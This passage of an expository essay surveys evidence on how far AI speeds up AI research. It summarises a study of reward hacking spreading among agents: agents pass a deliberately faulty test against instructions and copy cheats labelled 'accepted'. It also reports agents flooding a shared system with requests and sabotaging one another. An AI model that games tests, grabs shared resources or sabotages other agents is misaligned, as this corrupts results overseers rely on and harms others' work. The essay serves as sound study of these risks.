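Without a checker as strict as Lean, agents that build on one another's work can also copy bad habits, such as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making the program return the wrong answer for that one input.

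In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

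Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted".

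Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No submissions had labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

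The results depend on the model, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% versus 32%).

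Every task contained a faulty test, so the study can't show how often cheating would start in a real laboratory. It does show how one false improvement could undermine other agents' experiments. If an agent finds a flaw in a laboratory's evaluation and an automatic check accepts the resulting "gain", other agents could use the same trick or build on the false result, making their experiments less valuable too. Sharing results reduces duplicated work but also exposes more agents to a cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

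### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert expects losses like these to prevent runaway progress in AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each cycle, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks AI will become central to building AI but that friction will undermine all three conditions, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

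Lambert's argument rests partly on the "complexity brake," Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. In the research equation, this is a high β, which slows progress but doesn't necessarily make it fade.

Another part of the argument is that agents can automate only narrow research. Lambert notes that a model with a lower prediction error is not always more useful to people. In post-training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert also recalls the excitement around AutoML, which tried to automate model design between 2017 and 2022 but did not change how Lambert worked. The poor papers in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations support the concern that agents struggle with open-ended research. But today's agents can write code and run whole experiments,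 which AutoML's search methods could not, and Lambert expects them to take over basic model research as well.

Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300 or 400. Lambert expects AI models to face the same limit. The second Fermat run is a counterexample for at least one kind of work, because a single lead agent managed 999 helpers without a person assigning tasks. Lambert's other reason for diminishing returns, that agents built on similar models propose similar solutions, fits Anthropic's experiments well.

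People decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI to experiment with on its own. The Hyperdimensional essay likewise predicts that compute will still be divided through "bureaucratic process" and office politics, which would be much harder to automate than coding. Lambert does not consider the allocation of compute a substantial friction by itself. How much it matters depends on how often people make these decisions. If managers divide the chips once a quarter, an idea that proves promising in the second week may wait more than two months for a large experiment.

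Replacing the managers with agents would not end these contests. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, three agents received conflicting instructions for the same program and began to sabotage one another. Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A laboratory could avoid some of this by giving each agent or team a fixed budget, though someone would still have to set the budgets.

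Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size, and the conclusion depends on it. "Linear" progress is also ambiguous. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points, so steady exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line. If "linear" means linear on that index, Lambert's forecast is compatible with rapid progress, though not with progress that keeps speeding up. If efficiency itself grew only linearly, the total elasticity would have to be zero, far below the 0.92 that the chess estimates imply.

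### Review and approval

Human review is the serial step that a laboratory can most easily anticipate. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of which people spend checking the result. If agents do the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 hours, and checking takes up most of that time.

If agents propose 100 changes a day and a reviewer can judge only ten, 900 changes are waiting after ten days. Faster agents only lengthen the queue, because the reviewer still approves at most ten a day. Proposing 100 changes instead of ten helps the laboratory only if it can tell which ten deserve review.

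The main reply to Lambert, and to any argument from Amdahl's law, is that organisations redesign their work around whatever remains slow. Amdahl's limit applies to a fixed division of the work. If automatic tests that took almost no time replaced half of the ten hours of checking, the project would take 9.5 hours. It would be more than ten times faster than at the start, a speedup that was impossible under the old division.

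Companies are already making such changes. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes teams in which people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work, so people no longer guide each task. Cursor gave an agent the job of checking quality and resolving conflicts for a whole team, but removed the role because it created more bottlenecks than it solved and the other agents could already handle conflicts themselves.

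AI can also do some of the reviewing. Vaid's reviewer missed only one of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking. But those cheats were visible in short programs and broke an explicit rule. Judging whether an experiment supports a new training method is much harder, and the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were more lenient than the experts.

People will keep making some decisions because a mistake would be too serious, such as whether to start a training run that occupies much of a company's computing power or to give a new model access to internal systems. Three days of deliberation add only 3% to a 100-day development cycle. If automation shortens the rest of the cycle to ten days, the same three days add 30%, and managers come under more pressure to cut them.

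## How much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it

AI clearly speeds up some of the work at the leading laboratories, but published estimates range from less than twofold to twelvefold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because the polls asked about the speed of individual work and METR assessed the pace of model improvement.

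### Four measures of a speed-up

People use "speed-up" and "uplift" for at least four quantities:

- Output per person is how much work someone finishes in a given time, such as lines of code or experiments.
- Effective research labour is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to achieve what they achieve with it.
- The rate of algorithmic progress is how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows.
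- The rate of capability progress is how quickly the models improve, from better algorithms and more training compute together.

Output per person can overstate how much labour AI adds, because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude to make over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than that time.

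The definition of effective labour above follows Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It measures how much faster everyone would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, before the company would willingly give up AI. This differs from how many extra people the company would need without AI, because a faster worker is more useful than several workers at normal speed. It also differs from how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, because staff would have chosen different tasks.

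Redwood Research also offers a rough formula for turning labour into progress:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, algorithmic progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of capability progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which do not speed up. Capability progress therefore becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). The exponents behind this estimate are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make capability progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

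### What people produce with AI

METR's first randomised trial found that experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Much better tools have since replaced those, so the result can't be used to estimate AI's effect today.

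METR has struggled to repeat its earlier study of AI's effect on developers' speed. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up will be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who used several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

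A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, and worries mainly that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

The AI companies have more direct records of what their staff do. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark, who published these figures in June, warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Human review has also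 become a bottleneck because there is more code to check.

Anthropic's agents do especially well when someone else has set the goal. The company tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times faster.

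In the April experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

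Anthropic had picked 129 moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that scored 64% on the first set and 20% on the second would outdo the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of research decisions left room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is now better than people's.

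OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports how much the company's research staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

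The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent activity for every eight hours of human work, often with several agents running at once. Even if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, the total of 4.1 workdays would not quadruple effective labour. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, it would only double it. The true gain could be higher, because agents often work faster than people, or lower, because they need help.

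OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the AI agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown a great deal too.

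### From more code to more research

In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is one, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Other elasticities give similar answers. If researchers divide their time optimally, eight times the code implies about 2.7 times the research when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 times when it is 2. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write so much more of it unless coding has become extremely fast, so an eightfold increase would imply that coding was about 23 times as fast if σ is 0.5, but only about five times as fast if σ is 2. At the lower σ, the larger gain in speed roughly makes up for the poorer substitution.

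The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would have increased fourfold and research output would only have doubled. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job. Some people at METR disagree with the note's assumptions.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they could without any AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain, which is the figure used in the 2026 calibration. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question. It published the result in Mythos Preview's system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks.

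Redwood Research doubted that the fourfold figure could refer to effective labour. It guessed, with low confidence, that the increase was 1.55-fold, and thought that informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. By its formula, a 1.55-fold increase in effective labour would speed up capability progress by only about 18%. If Redwood Research believed the fourfold figure, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. It complained that Anthropic had given almost no details of the poll, such as the exact question or how long people spent answering.

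Redwood Research and Anthropic also disagree about how much such a gain would speed up overall progress. Anthropic's system card put the uplift needed to double progress at roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research puts it at about 5.3-fold and cites a model by the AI Futures Project that would require about eightfold. For 40-fold to be right in Redwood Research's formula, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. An exponent that low would mean that progress depended much more on chips than on staff, so even very productive staff would speed it up little.

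Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one that the company had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

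### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff surveys and code counts measure the inputs to research, but an outside team can also measure the results by checking whether models are improving faster than before. METR notes that this evidence always lags, because a better research method affects the measurements only after the company has used it to build a model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up an AI laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.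 The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed of progress, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
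| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, with other evidence | about 2 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in the models' scores, and not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

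The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress as of October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

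METR did not find that AI could make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and researchers described only "signs of life" of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If so, the shortages of chips, time and good judgement described in earlier sections are not yet severe enough to stop the acceleration at Anthropic. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or how close any bottleneck might be.

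### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

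Outsiders can compare the scores of public models with Epoch AI's index and fit their own trends to the AECI graph that METR published. They can't check METR's claim that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, or the reasons behind the 80% guess. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the secret evidence is stronger than the public graph. That may be true of the evidence for the acceleration, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

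METR disclosed two further limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

The companies' figures may be biased, because the companies have something to sell. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came out days after the company had filed to go public. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how much more work AI makes worthwhile for businesses.

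Anthropic sometimes describes its speedup in the less impressive way. Benzinga (2026) reports that in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR saw put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic has a reason to boast about its speed, but it also has a reason to understate it, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace.

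In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in November Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

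### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025, but it may have been catching up with OpenAI, having learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning (training on graded tasks) a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. If agents had caused a second acceleration on top of that one, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

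This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The catching-up theory also fits METR's view that something other than AI caused much of the speedup in late 2025. AI could still have become the main cause later, but the evidence that persuaded METR of this is secret, so the public has little basis for the 80% figure beyond METR's opinion.

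A single large model could also make a steady trend look steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the AECI data and found that they match a sudden jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate. On this reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Mowshowitz replies that scores from unreleased models have made it hard to believe that there was only a jump. dprkay agrees, and disputes only how much faster progress became after the jump. The refitted trends rest on few models, with large errors, so they don't settle the matter.

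More chips could speed up progress without any help from AI. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but experiment compute could still have contributed. In Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress by about 37%, even if nobody works any faster.

More staff could also explain an acceleration. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. But hiring explains an acceleration only if it has sped up, because the earlier trend already included steady growth in staff.

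Benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Developers can train models to do well on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and METR warns that such overfitting could have raised its estimate. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Public discoveries might offer a way to check how much AI speeds up research without relying on benchmarks or company records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. Of the three, the record of algorithms is the closest to what an AI laboratory does. But it leaves out whatever the laboratories keep secret, and a count alone does not show how important each discovery was.

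### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

If AI really has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have increased effective labour much more. Cotra works backwards from METR's result in four steps:

1. Capability progress is about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main cause.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Algorithmic progress must therefore be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause.
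3. Labour and experiment compute are equally important, with a σ of one, and only labour has grown faster than before. The increase in labour then has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or 4- to 9-fold.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the uplift may have to be about tenfold.

The figures in the second step depend on what share of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If the share was two thirds, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate of progress, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If the share was one half, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast.

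Tenfold labour here means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, as if ten days passed at Anthropic for each day outside. Cotra thinks the company probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

Uncertainty about METR's estimate grows at each step. The table shows the results of applying the second and third steps to several estimates, assuming that algorithms supplied two thirds of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

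| Speed of capability progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1-fold |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3-fold |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16-fold |

If AI caused only 80% of a twofold acceleration, the required increase in labour would fall from 6.3-fold to 4.8-fold. The weight given to labour matters even more. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as Ho and Whitfill guess, a twofold acceleration would require nearly 16 times the labour.

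With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, so it could not by itself have made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, the strictest forms of the compute bottleneck argument are therefore probably wrong, at least for the kind of research that Anthropic did in 2026.

The fourth step may add more than Cotra allows. Keeping algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old rate requires research effort to double 2.5 times as often as it used to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort previously grew about threefold a year. If the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, three months at the faster pace would raise the required increase in labour from 6.3-fold to about 14-fold, and six months would raise it to about 32-fold.

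A 32-fold uplift is far above anything Anthropic's staff have reported. AI alone is therefore unlikely to have kept algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old rate for most of the year, unless labour matters more than Cotra assumes. A shorter or smaller acceleration would fit the staff's reports better, and so would one that began for reasons other than AI, as METR believes this one did.

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold average from Anthropic's internal polls. The polls support the estimate only weakly, because staff answered by adding emoji reactions to a message, and METR gave the polls little weight. Staff were also asked about their own work, and AI can speed that up without speeding up the choice of problems or the interpretation of results as much.

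### Figures that laboratories could publish

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues derived depends on quantities that only the laboratories can measure well. Four would help most:

- How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing over the whole development process, not just in pretraining.
- How fast research effort is growing, with separate figures for staff, experiment compute and inference compute. Without them, nobody outside can tell how much of the progress comes from AI and how much from hiring and chips.
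- How much more research a laboratory gets done when it adopts a better model. So far, the only direct evidence comes from surveys of staff.
- What share of research spending goes to running AI researchers. Naam's sceptical conclusion depends on it, and OpenAI has published only how fast AI coding's share of its research compute grew, not how large that share is.

Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of staff and compute, which would also test the value of σ that Cotra has to assume in the third step. A laboratory could test the effect of a better model in a similar way, by giving it to some research teams a few weeks before the others and comparing the two groups' results.

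Better surveys would cost much less. Redwood Research wants laboratories to publish the exact questions and define the kind of uplift they mean. It would survey staff who understand the different definitions, even if they are not a representative sample, and would prefer that an outside organisation interview them. METR recommends larger samples and finer answer options.
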